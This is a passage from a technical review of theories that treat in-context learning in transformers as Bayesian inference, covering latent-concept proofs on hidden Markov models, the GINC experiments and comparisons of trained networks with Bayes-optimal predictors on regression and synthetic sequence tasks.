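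The claim about training is that gradient descent works like Bayesian inference, with the weights as the hypotheses and the training set as the data. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how probable a given function is when one draws weights at random and keeps those that fit the data, then compared this with how often stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches) arrives at that function. The two correlated strongly, with smaller differences that depended on training settings. The five premises don't depend on this claim, because any optimiser that reaches the minimum will do. A network too small to represent the Bayes-optimal predictor will also miss it even if its weights are a perfect posterior sample. Agarwal and colleagues found that their small transformers reproduced Bayesian predictions almost exactly, but they explicitly do not claim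 that training produces a posterior over weights.

The claim about internal state is that the network represents a posterior somewhere in its activations. Outputs that match Bayesian predictions cannot settle whether it does, and Feder and Urbanke write of their own results that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a network could make the Bayesian prediction by counting heads and flips and applying Laplace's rule. Those two counts determine the posterior, but whether storing them amounts to representing it depends partly on how we define representation.

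Direct evidence of Bayesian computation has to come from inside the network. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that trained networks and Bayes-optimal algorithms could approximately simulate one another, which suggests that their computational structure is similar as well as their behaviour. For transformers, the clearest tests use hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between unobserved states and emit symbols. The best predictor tracks a probability for each state. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear projection of a small transformer's activations recovered those probabilities.

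Balcells and colleagues extended this to the six language models with their strings of letters. They fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct state probabilities and tested it on positions left out of the fit. At the best layer it explained 83% to 99% of the variation, while regressions on shuffled or random probabilities explained almost none. They then replaced the part of the activations that the regression had identified with an unrelated set of state probabilities, which made the models' predictions much worse. Interventions that preserved the correct probabilities left the predictions about as good as before, so the models were using this information. However, this information is a posterior over the hidden state of the current process. A posterior over processes would be a closer analogue of a task posterior. The models must also have inferred which process was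 generating the letters, but the researchers did not test for that posterior with their regressions.

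## Latent concepts and the hidden Markov model analysis

The theorems about the lowest loss do not cover prompts that look unlike the training text, such as lists of worked examples. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal next-token predictor for synthetic text generated by hidden Markov models still finds the right task from such a prompt, provided that each example carries enough information about the task. They also trained small networks on this kind of text to see how far the result holds for real models.

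### Text from a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence by moving between hidden states and emitting a visible symbol from each. Two probability tables define it. The transition table gives the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state. The emission table gives the chance that a state produces each symbol. In a toy model of biographies, the hidden states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The state "nationality" emits words such as "German" and "Polish", and the transition table makes an occupation likely to come next. A reader has to infer the states from the words.

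In the setting of Xie and colleagues, a concept $\theta$ determines the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. Each document is generated from a single concept drawn from a prior. For example, one concept might make transitions from names to nationalities likely, and another from names to occupations. The pretraining distribution is therefore a mixture over concepts, which serve as the latent tasks.

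Prompts are generated differently, as a series of examples that all share one concept, $\theta^*$, called the prompt concept. Each example starts from a freshly drawn hidden state and runs for $k$ tokens under $\theta^*$. The first $k-1$ tokens are the input and the last is the output. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples. After $n$ examples, the prompt ends with a test input without its output.

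The noise comes from the joins between examples, since the transitions inside an example are the same as in training text. If each join has a probability of one in a thousand, twenty joins multiply the probability of the prompt by $10^{-60}$. A factor that is the same under every concept cancels in Bayes' theorem, so a low probability does not by itself distort the inference. But the joins may be more probable under a wrong concept than under the right one, and then each join counts as evidence for the wrong concept.

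### The proof, step by step

Since Xie and colleagues assume an exactly fitted model, the proof is pure probability theory and involves no transformers. Write $S_n$ for the $n$ examples with their delimiters and $x$ for the test input. The posterior odds of a wrong concept $\theta$ against the prompt concept are

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid S_n,x)}{p(\theta^*\mid S_n,x)}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\ln\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

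The quantity $r_n(\theta)$ is the log-likelihood ratio per example. If it converges to a negative number for every wrong concept, the odds of those concepts relative to the true one shrink exponentially with the number of examples, whatever the prior was. The rest of the proof gives conditions under which this convergence holds.

The task would be easy if the examples were independent under each concept, since the likelihood would then be a product with one factor per example. In a hidden Markov model they are dependent, because the hidden state at the end of one example influences the start of the next. Xie and colleagues use the delimiter to break this link. They assume that a special set of hidden states always emits the delimiter and that no other state ever does. A delimiter therefore reveals that the process is in one of those states, though not which one. They also assume limits on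 how much the probability of reaching a delimiter state varies between concepts. The likelihood then factorises approximately:

$$p(S_n,x\mid\theta)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{n}O(1)\;p(O_i\mid\theta)$$

Here $O_i$ is the $i$-th example, and $O(1)$ is a factor that stays within fixed limits for any prompt length. In logarithms, each join adds at most a constant $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ in favour of the wrong concept.

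As $n$ grows, the average over examples approaches its expected value:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(O\mid\theta)}{p(O\mid\theta^*)}\right]+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The expectation equals the divergence of the prompt's examples from $\theta^*$ minus their divergence from $\theta$. The divergence from $\theta^*$ is above zero only because the examples begin in states that training documents may seldom begin in. It is at most $\epsilon_{\text{start}}=\ln(1/c)$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that $\theta^*$ gives to any starting state. The divergence from $\theta$ is the signal, and it splits into one term for each token of the example:

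$$\lim_{n\to\infty} r_n(\theta)\;\le\;-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)+\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two concepts' predictions for the $j$-th token. The limit is negative if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

Xie and colleagues call $\theta^*$ distinguishable when this inequality holds for every other concept. Input tokens count towards the sum as much as the output token does, so the inputs alone may be enough to identify a task.

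Suppose that each token carries 0.3 nats of information against the closest wrong concept and that the two errors add up to 2 nats. Examples then need at least seven tokens to meet the condition, because seven tokens carry 2.1 nats and six carry 1.8. With seven tokens the margin is only 0.1 nats per example, so the proof guarantees that the wrong concept's likelihood ratio falls to roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, after about 50 examples. With ten tokens the margin is 1 nat, and the same guarantee takes about five examples.

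The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so in-context learning can succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee. With six-token examples the upper limit on $r_n$ is +0.2, but the true value may still be negative. Both error terms describe the worst case, and the start error can be very pessimistic. Starting-state probabilities sum to one, so with 100 hidden states the smallest probability is at most 0.01 and $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ is at least 4.6 nats. If prompts start uniformly in ten of those states and training documents start uniformly in all 100, the actual mismatch is at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats.

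Even after the posterior has settled on $\theta^*$, the model may predict the wrong answer because the test input's first hidden state is drawn from a different distribution in the prompt than in training. After the last delimiter, the model uses the training distribution to predict that state. Xie and colleagues assume that the two distributions are close relative to the gap in probability between the best answer and the runner-up. If those answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the distributions must differ by less than 0.075 in the probability of any event. No answer's probability then changes by more than 0.15, so the best answer remains the most probable.

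Theorem 1 combines these steps. If $\theta^*$ is distinguishable, the model's most probable answer approaches the most probable answer under $\theta^*$ as the number of examples goes to infinity, and no predictor has a lower error rate in that limit. The theorem covers only the most probable answer and gives no rate of convergence. It also assumes that $\theta^*$ belongs to the training family, so it doesn't apply to tasks outside that family.

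### When concepts cannot be told apart

If concepts vary continuously, some concept always lies so close to $\theta^*$ that the condition fails. Xie and colleagues show that confusing such a concept with $\theta^*$ matters less as examples get longer. Summed over all $k$ tokens, a concept that fails the condition differs from $\theta^*$ by less than the combined error, which is 2 nats in the example above. The average difference per token is then at most about $2/(k-1)$, so the wrong concept makes nearly the same predictions as the right one. Theorem 3 states this for test inputs of random length. Theorem 2 covers inputs of fixed length, assuming that predictions change smoothly with the concept.

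Xie and colleagues describe the extra error as roughly of order $1/k$, which is correct for the divergence. But for long examples, the bound on the extra error rate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{k}$, because the function they use to convert a divergence $d$ into an error rate behaves like $\sqrt{2d}$ when $d$ is small. With a combined error of 2 nats, 11-token examples give a divergence of at most 0.2 nats and an error rate up to 61 percentage points above the best possible. With 41-token examples, the limit falls to 31 points. The bounds establish the direction of the effect but are too loose to predict accuracy.

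### The GINC experiments

To test the theory on networks that fit their training data only approximately, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC (Generative IN-Context learning). Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities, which stand for people such as Einstein, with one of ten properties, such as nationality. A fixed table assigns each pair a token, a meaningless string like "aw". At each step, the entity stays the same at least 90% of the time, and the property changes according to the document's concept. The dataset has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents, about 10 million tokens in all. The prompts contain 0 to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. The correct answer is always the most probable token under the prompt concept, so randomness in the answers does not limit accuracy.

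Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an older design that reads a sequence token by token and keeps a running summary.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
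| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM, 6 layers | 28 | 1.35 | 96% |

The theory cannot explain the differences between the networks. The LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the 12-layer transformer but scored 15 points higher on prompts, so loss on ordinary documents evidently does not determine how a network handles unusual ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does well because its running summary resembles how a hidden Markov model works. They also attribute the gain from 12 to 16 layers, at equal loss, to size, but the results varied by several points between training runs and the intervals overlap. With a vocabulary of 150 tokens, where each token reveals more about its hidden state, every network scored at least 93%.

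In-context learning failed under three changes to the set-up. A four-layer transformer trained on documents from a single concept did not improve with additional examples. Training on random sequences that contained every possible transition also failed to produce the ability, so a network needs more than exposure to all the individual transitions. The transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts outside its training family. This last failure is weak evidence about models trained on many tasks, because the training data covered only five concepts. In regression experiments, transformers given enough training tasks do learn new ones.

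Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each. Accuracy within a set varied by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the order. The approximate factorisation is a product over examples, which does not depend on their order, so the theory does not readily explain this variation except through the errors at the joins. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar joins interfere with the network's predictions before enough signal has accumulated.

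They also tested the prediction about example length on GPT-3 using LAMBADA, a task in which the model completes the last word of a passage. Five examples of 200 to 300 characters gave 69.8% accuracy, and five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples twice gave 69.6%, and ten different short examples gave 71.4%. The pattern fits the theory, but the differences are only a point or two and come from a single model.

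Researchers still use GINC as a test bed. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the dataset to check a later theory, and other researchers have fit Bayesian learning curves to models trained on it.

### Finite prompts and imperfect models

Several analyses from 2023 drop some of the proof's idealisations. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) drops the assumptions of an infinite prompt and a perfectly trained model. It allows any mixture of latent tasks, not only hidden Markov models, and proves that the likelihood of a wrong task relative to the right one falls exponentially with the number of examples. The number of examples needed is therefore finite and grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. Pretraining error does no harm if it is small compared with the gap between the best answer and the alternatives.

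Their assumptions play the same roles as those of Xie and colleagues. Two strings on either side of a line break must be nearly independent given the task, with a constant $c_1$ (1 for exact independence) measuring how nearly. Every token must have a probability above some $c_2$ after every string, and every task must have a prior probability above some $c_3$, which limits the mixture to a finite number of tasks. The tasks must also differ enough, and the key lemma sets the threshold at

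$$\mathrm{KL}>8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $c_2$ is below 1/50,000, so the lemma requires more than 86 nats of divergence per example.

Wies and colleagues prove that the result still holds when the labels in the prompt are random, consistent with the experiments in which language models did well despite random answers. The size of the threshold explains why. Two tasks that share the same inputs and differ only in a one-token answer can diverge by at most $\ln(1/c_2)$, which is always below the threshold, so the theorem covers only tasks that can be identified from the inputs alone. If a prompt contains film reviews and the task might be to label either their sentiment or their genre, only the labels can distinguish the two tasks, and the guarantee does not apply.

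### Concepts without hidden Markov models

Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, replaces the transition table with an intention, which is whatever a writer means to convey. A language is unambiguous if every message has only one possible intention, as a computer program does. It is $\varepsilon$-ambiguous if the probability that a message had some other intention is at most $\varepsilon$. Jiang argues that useful languages must have a small $\varepsilon$, and that an ideal model's distance from the correct prediction is at most the product of the ambiguities of the instruction, the examples and the test input. If there are four examples and every ambiguity is 0.3, the product is $0.3^6$, or about 0.0007.

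Multiplying the probabilities in this way is not valid in general. If two intentions are equally likely and two messages each leave a probability of 0.3 on the wrong one, each message favours the right intention by 7 to 3. Together they favour it by 49 to 9, which leaves 0.16 on the wrong intention, not 0.09. The ambiguity does shrink exponentially in this case, but more slowly than Jiang's formula implies. In Jiang's simulations, a small transformer trained on synthetic languages with six intentions behaved as the general argument predicts. Its distance from the correct distribution was small for an unambiguous language, larger for ambiguous ones, and fell as the prompt grew.

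Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, also do not use hidden Markov models. They treat a concept as a continuous variable and assume that a task follows one of two causal patterns. Either the input and the concept determine the output, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful, or the output and the concept determine the input, as when a writer's opinion shapes the review. They prove that the in-context predictor can never outperform a classifier that knows the concept. They also claim that the two perform equally only if the posterior puts probability one on the right concept. This condition is stronger than necessary, since a posterior probability of 0.9 on that concept often gives the same top answer.

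They used this idea to choose examples for real language models. They froze GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion weights, and trained ten new tokens for each task to represent its concept. From 100 candidates, they then chose the four examples that made those tokens most probable, meaning the ones from which the model could best infer the concept. Across eight text classification datasets and eight GPT models, these examples raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% in relative terms over randomly chosen ones. Choosing examples with random tokens instead of trained ones gave no gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, examples chosen using the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, raised that model's accuracy from 11.4% to 19.3%.

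The same examples helped models of very different sizes, so what makes an example informative is not specific to one model. The order of the examples hardly mattered on most of the datasets, unlike in GINC, and Wang and colleagues suspect that order matters mainly when the examples are poorly chosen. The experiment supports the claim that examples work by identifying a task, but it does not establish that the models compute a posterior, since a model that learned in some other way might also do better with clear, representative examples.

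### An open-ended space of tasks

All these analyses treat in-context learning as choosing among tasks already in the pretraining mixture. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, object that people give language models far too many different tasks for a fixed list to be plausible. They assume that text comes from a grammar that builds documents out of reusable operations, such as "name the capital of" or "repeat this for each country". A task then has a prior probability even if it appears in no training document, as long as the operations can be combined to produce it.

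Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor for such text. Two quantities determine how many mistakes it makes. The description length $D$ of a task is the number of steps the grammar needs to express it. The iteration complexity $R_n$ measures how much harder it is for the grammar to express $n$ repetitions of an operation on different objects than to express one. Summed over prompts with one example, two examples and so on up to $n$, the expected number of wrong answers is at most of order

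$$R_n+D$$

The argument resembles the one for the $\ln(N)/n$ bound on a mixture of $N$ tasks. A task's prior probability falls at most exponentially with its description length $D$, every surprising token shifts the posterior towards the right explanation, and the total surprise cannot exceed the logarithm of the inverse prior. If $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, the error rate on long prompts goes to zero. Under this theory, an unnatural task, such as pairing sports with animals, takes more examples than a natural one, but a strong enough predictor eventually learns it.

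Hahn and Goyal also identified an implicit assumption in Xie and colleagues' analysis. In a mixture of hidden Markov models, a document keeps the same concept throughout, though it may move from one entity to another. Hahn and Goyal describe this as a simple loop already contained in the hidden Markov model. The training text therefore tends to place similar passages about different people next to each other, which makes it natural to continue a list of names and nationalities. If biographies never followed one another, nothing in the training text would favour continuing the list.

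To test the difference, they trained transformers of up to 85 million weights on 500 million tokens of artificial text about 30 objects and 10 functions, then tested them on tasks such as applying a function to an object, inverting it, or composing two functions. Networks trained on a mixture of five hidden Markov models, closely following GINC, could not solve these tasks. Networks trained on ready-made prompts could only apply a function. Networks trained on the compositional text were nearly perfect on the simplest tasks and partly successful on harder ones, and they could combine two functions that no training document had used together. Because the compositional text came from a small programming language with loops and conditions, its documents resembled the test tasks more than ordinary prose would.

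### What a concept is in real text

In GINC a concept is one of five known tables, but researchers have proposed many definitions for real text. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a concept as a bundle of document-level statistics. A "news topics" concept, for example, covers the vocabulary of news, the format of an article and the relation between an article and its topic. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the label "wiki-bio" for the concept behind Wikipedia biographies. Mao and colleagues also list topics in the statistical sense and vectors inside a network that carry information about a task, and they would accept any latent information that helps in-context learning. A definition this wide again risks making the account trivially true.

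Theorists concede that they have no direct access to the latent concepts. Jiang calls the unknown space of intentions an insurmountable obstacle to explicit modeling, and argues that a large model avoids this by learning the distribution of the text itself. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the prior over tasks as inaccessible and instead studies how precisely a prompt identifies its task. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) starts from a mixture over latent tasks so general that the posterior has essentially infinitely many dimensions. It then restricts the tasks to simple processes in which the only relevant evidence is the counts of tokens or of short runs of tokens. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the tasks no longer resemble those in real prompts.

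Some evidence from real models suggests that concepts are narrower than their names imply. The Stanford AI Lab's post describes a study by Razeghi and colleagues of arithmetic in GPT-J, an open language model with public training data. GPT-J was more accurate on numbers that appeared more often in its training text. This frequency should matter little if the model only had to recognise the task as "multiplication" and then apply a general rule. The post's explanation is that familiar terms give better evidence about the concept. The model may also never have had a single concept of multiplication, only many associations with particular numbers.

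In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of in-context learning in real training text. They searched for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find these pairs automatically, they trained a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checked whether its prediction of the later phrase improved. In the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, then continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Accuracy on nine simple in-context tasks fell by 51% relative to models that continued training on clean text. Replacing the same number of tokens at random places reduced it by 2%.

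Training on the random tokens teaches a model that patterns do not continue, so the 51% partly reflects unlearning and may overstate how much of the ability originally came from such pairs. The result still supports Hahn and Goyal's emphasis on repetition, but it fits less well with the idea that each document has one concept. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, and a single medical abstract contained several pairs, some matching in grammar, some in subject matter and some in wording. To continue such a text well, a model has to track many overlapping patterns at once, each of which could count as a latent task.

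## Comparing trained transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor

Because the true distribution of web text is unknown, researchers compare transformers with the Bayes-optimal predictor on artificial data. They choose a task prior simple enough that the optimal predictions can be calculated exactly. They then generate millions of sequences, drawing a new task from the prior for each, and train a transformer to predict the next item. After training, they freeze the weights, give the transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same new prompts, and compare their predictions.

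Average loss can hide differences between predictors. In linear regression without noise, many methods give the right answer once the examples determine the function, so an average over long prompts consists mostly of cases where the methods agree. Short prompts are more informative, because several functions fit the examples and different methods choose different ones. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, therefore compared predictors at each prompt length, using two measures. One is the average squared difference between two predictors' answers to the same question. For the other, they kept the examples fixed, queried the network at many new inputs, fitted a linear function to its answers, and compared the fitted weights with those of a known method.

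### Linear regression as the reference case

Suppose each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, $y_i=w^\top x_i+\varepsilon_i$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. These experiments train the network with squared loss, and for any prediction $\hat y$ after data $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat y)^2\mid D]=\mathrm{Var}(y\mid D)+\left(\mathbb{E}[y\mid D]-\hat y\right)^2$$

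Only the last term depends on $\hat y$, and it is zero when $\hat y$ is the posterior mean. To find that mean, take the logarithm of prior times likelihood:

$$\ln p(w\mid D)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2+\text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ shows that the most probable $w$ minimises

$$\sum_i(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The log posterior is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian and its mean coincides with its peak. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, the best estimate $\hat w$ solves a set of linear equations, and the prediction for a new input is the sum of its entries weighted by $\hat w$:

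$$\left(\tau^2X^\top X+\sigma^2I\right)\hat w=\tau^2X^\top y$$

With a single input, the estimated slope is $\sum x_iy_i$ divided by $\sum x_i^2+\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Take a prior variance of 1 and two examples, an output of 1.5 at input 1 and an output of 2 at input 2:

| Examples seen | Slope, no penalty | Slope, noise variance 0.25 | Slope, noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.5/1 = 1.50 | 1.5/1.25 = 1.20 | 1.5/2 = 0.75 |
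| Both | 5.5/5 = 1.10 | 5.5/5.25 = 1.05 | 5.5/6 = 0.92 |

At input 3, the three methods predict 3.30, 3.14 and 2.75. With a noise variance of 1, the penalty has the same effect as adding an imaginary example with input 1 and output 0, much as Laplace's rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The differences shrink as real examples accumulate.

With a noise variance of 1, the slope still has a posterior variance of 1/6 after both examples, so the true line's value at input 3 has a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.2. A network trained with squared loss outputs only the 2.75. Its agreement with ridge regression therefore shows that it matches the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, but not whether it represents the spread.

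The penalty goes to zero as the noise does. If there are fewer examples than weights, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly in this limit, and the Bayes-optimal predictor uses the shortest one because the Gaussian prior favours short vectors.

### The early regression experiments

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear functions of 20 variables, with new Gaussian weights for every prompt. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares reaches zero after 20. Memorised weight vectors cannot explain the transformer's accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2.

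"What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?" compares a transformer with standard algorithms. For noiseless linear functions, least squares is also the Bayes-optimal predictor, but the paper has no exact Bayesian benchmark for its other function families. When only three of the 20 weights were non-zero, the transformer's error after 10 examples was 0.09, against 0.08 for Lasso, a form of least squares that favours zero weights. On small random decision trees, its error after 100 examples was 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which alone determined the trees' outputs. Under the Bayesian account, the remaining gap exists because the transformer had trained on trees from exactly this distribution and XGBoost had not.

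In two of their tests outside the training distribution, the transformer stayed close to the exact predictor only once. When they added noise to the outputs, its error was close to that of least squares for most prompt lengths and showed the same spike near 20 examples. Ridge regression would have been more accurate, but a predictor whose prior contains no noise would not use it. When they multiplied the inputs by three, the transformer's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. The exact predictor would still have had zero error, since scaling the inputs leaves the function linear. The network had evidently learned a method that worked only for inputs of roughly the usual size.

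Akyürek and colleagues tested the Bayesian prediction about noise by varying the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior weight variance $\tau^2$ in an eight-dimensional problem. They compared the transformer with ridge regression at a range of penalties, using prompts with fewer than eight examples. In every setting, the penalty that best matched the transformer was the Bayes-optimal $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Neither variance is given in the prompt, and the noise is hard to estimate from so few examples, so the network must have learned the right penalty from its training data. On noiseless data, its predictions followed the minimum-norm solution.

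On noiseless data, only networks with eight or more layers matched least squares. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression with a positive penalty. The best penalty was zero, so their predictions resembled those of a Bayesian who wrongly assumes noise. One-layer networks came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Akyürek and colleagues also constructed weights that let a transformer carry out steps of gradient descent or ridge regression, but comparing outputs cannot show which procedure a trained network uses.

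### Non-linear functions and mixtures of families

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, extended the comparison to functions that are linear only after a transformation of the input, such as Fourier series, which are weighted sums of sines and cosines. With Gaussian weights and no noise, the Bayes-optimal predictor again uses the shortest weight vector that fits the examples, computed on the sines and cosines instead of the raw input.

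Transformers closely matched the Bayes-optimal predictor on Fourier series and on sums of products of two inputs. On Haar wavelets, which are step-shaped functions, the standard 12-layer network had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, while the exact predictor and a 24-layer network both had 0.07. On weighted sums of random cosines, the networks did well with one or four inputs but not with ten, where the error barely improved after about 15 examples and stayed far above the optimum. When the posterior had no usable formula, such as when every weight was either 1 or −1, Panwar and colleagues approximated it by random sampling. The transformer's error was close to that of the approximation and sometimes slightly lower, presumably because sampling is inexact.

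They also mixed families of functions. If a prompt comes from family 1 with prior probability $\alpha_1$ or family 2 with prior probability $\alpha_2$, the Bayes-optimal prediction is

$$\hat y=\beta_1\hat y_1+\beta_2\hat y_2,\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,p_i(\text{prompt})}{\alpha_1p_1(\text{prompt})+\alpha_2p_2(\text{prompt})}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the best prediction for family $i$ alone, and $\beta_i$ is the posterior probability of that family. In their clearest test, functions had ten weights. Nine were standard Gaussian, and the remaining one was 3 in one family and −3 in the other. Before any examples, the best estimate of that weight is 0, which occurs in neither family. Suppose the first example has a 1 in that position, the squares of the other nine inputs sum to 9, and the output is 3. The two families predict outputs centred on 3 and −3, each with variance 9, so the likelihood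 ratio is $e^{36/18}$, or about 7.4. The posterior probability of the first family is then 0.88, and the estimate of the weight moves to 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3, or about 2.3.

The transformer's errors and implied weights were almost identical to those of the mixture predictor at every prompt length. Panwar and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a model first recognises the task and then solves it. This match rules out an early, all-or-nothing choice of family, but a network that estimated the probability of each family in one layer and blended the two answers in a later one would make the same predictions.

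Their Fourier experiments bear on simplicity bias, the tendency to prefer simple hypotheses. When all training functions had the same ten frequencies, the network showed no preference for low frequencies after two examples. When training mixed families with different maximum frequencies, the network preferred low ones, because they occur in every family and high ones occur in few. Training data weighted towards high frequencies produced the opposite preference. In these experiments the preference came from the task prior, with no sign that the transformer added its own.

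Transformers departed from the Bayesian predictor on some functions outside the training families. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on functions built from one fixed set of 20 products of inputs, then tested it on functions built from other products. The network mostly made the same errors as the Bayesian predictor, even when the two sets had nothing in common. The researchers then trained networks on varying numbers of sets of ten products, drawn from about 29 billion possible sets. Networks trained on few sets did badly on new ones, as a predictor with a prior over only the training sets would. With thousands of training sets, they did equally well on old and new sets. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the actual training distribution would not do this, because it gives the new sets zero prior probability. The networks behaved as if their prior covered all the possible sets, which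 lowered their accuracy on the training sets. When the training tasks are a finite list, a network can therefore be compared with two plausible priors, one over the listed tasks and one over all possible tasks.

### Sequences with shared hidden structure

The regression experiments use independent examples of one function. Feder and Urbanke instead trained transformers on sequences of symbols in which evidence from one place helps prediction in another. They used six kinds of source, each with a computable Bayesian predictor for comparison. These include the sources with hidden coordinates described above, in which the pairing of symbols to coordinates is either fixed or redrawn for every sequence.

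The simplest source of sequences is a coin whose bias is redrawn for each sequence. One network was trained on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both then predicted the same flips of 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors was 2.290 bits. A network that only tracked the frequency of heads would not gain this advantage from its training prior.

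The other sources have 64 symbols. In the shared-base source, some symbols are common throughout a sequence and others are rare. What follows a symbol depends on these base frequencies and on that symbol's own tendencies, which modify the base frequencies more in some sequences than in others. A transition from one symbol is therefore evidence about the base frequencies, which affect what follows every other symbol. The uniform-base source is a control in which all symbols have the same base frequency, so there are no differences in base frequency to learn. The mixed source draws each sequence from the fixed-pairing, uniform-base or shared-base family.

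The table gives each network's loss in excess of the exact Bayesian predictor's, at the prompt length where the excess was largest and in the worse run where there were two:

| Source | Two layers (bits) | Larger network (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, fixed pairing | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) |
| Coordinates, pairing redrawn | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) |
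| Shared base, first 64 symbols | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) |
| Mixture of three families, first four symbols | 0.020 | 0.008 (four layers) |

The eight-layer networks also trained on four times as many sequences as the two-layer ones. None of the networks compared has more than 26 million weights, which is tiny for a language model.

The excess often peaks at intermediate lengths. When the pairing was redrawn for every sequence, the eight-layer networks' excess was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols and about 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke argue that early predictions stay close to the prior and late ones close to the observed frequencies, while in between the Bayesian predictor must average over many still-plausible pairings. Comparing the predictors only at the end of the prompt would miss this peak.

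### Changing the source after training

Training selects for low loss on familiar sequences, so low loss there is consistent with several explanations. Two rules can agree on nearly every sequence that the prior generates and disagree on others. To tell such rules apart, Feder and Urbanke froze the networks, changed the source without signaling the change to the networks or the Bayesian predictor, and compared how they responded. The Bayesian predictor is no longer optimal outside the training family, so a network can do better or worse than it.

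In one such test, which shuffled the symbols, the transformer's error after 1,024 symbols almost equalled the Bayesian predictor's. But after 32 symbols, the two-layer network's loss was still 0.209 bits above the Bayesian predictor's, and the four-layer networks' loss was 0.062 bits above. Because predictors with equal loss can still make different predictions, the study also measured the divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. For the two-layer network, it was below 0.005 bits at the end.

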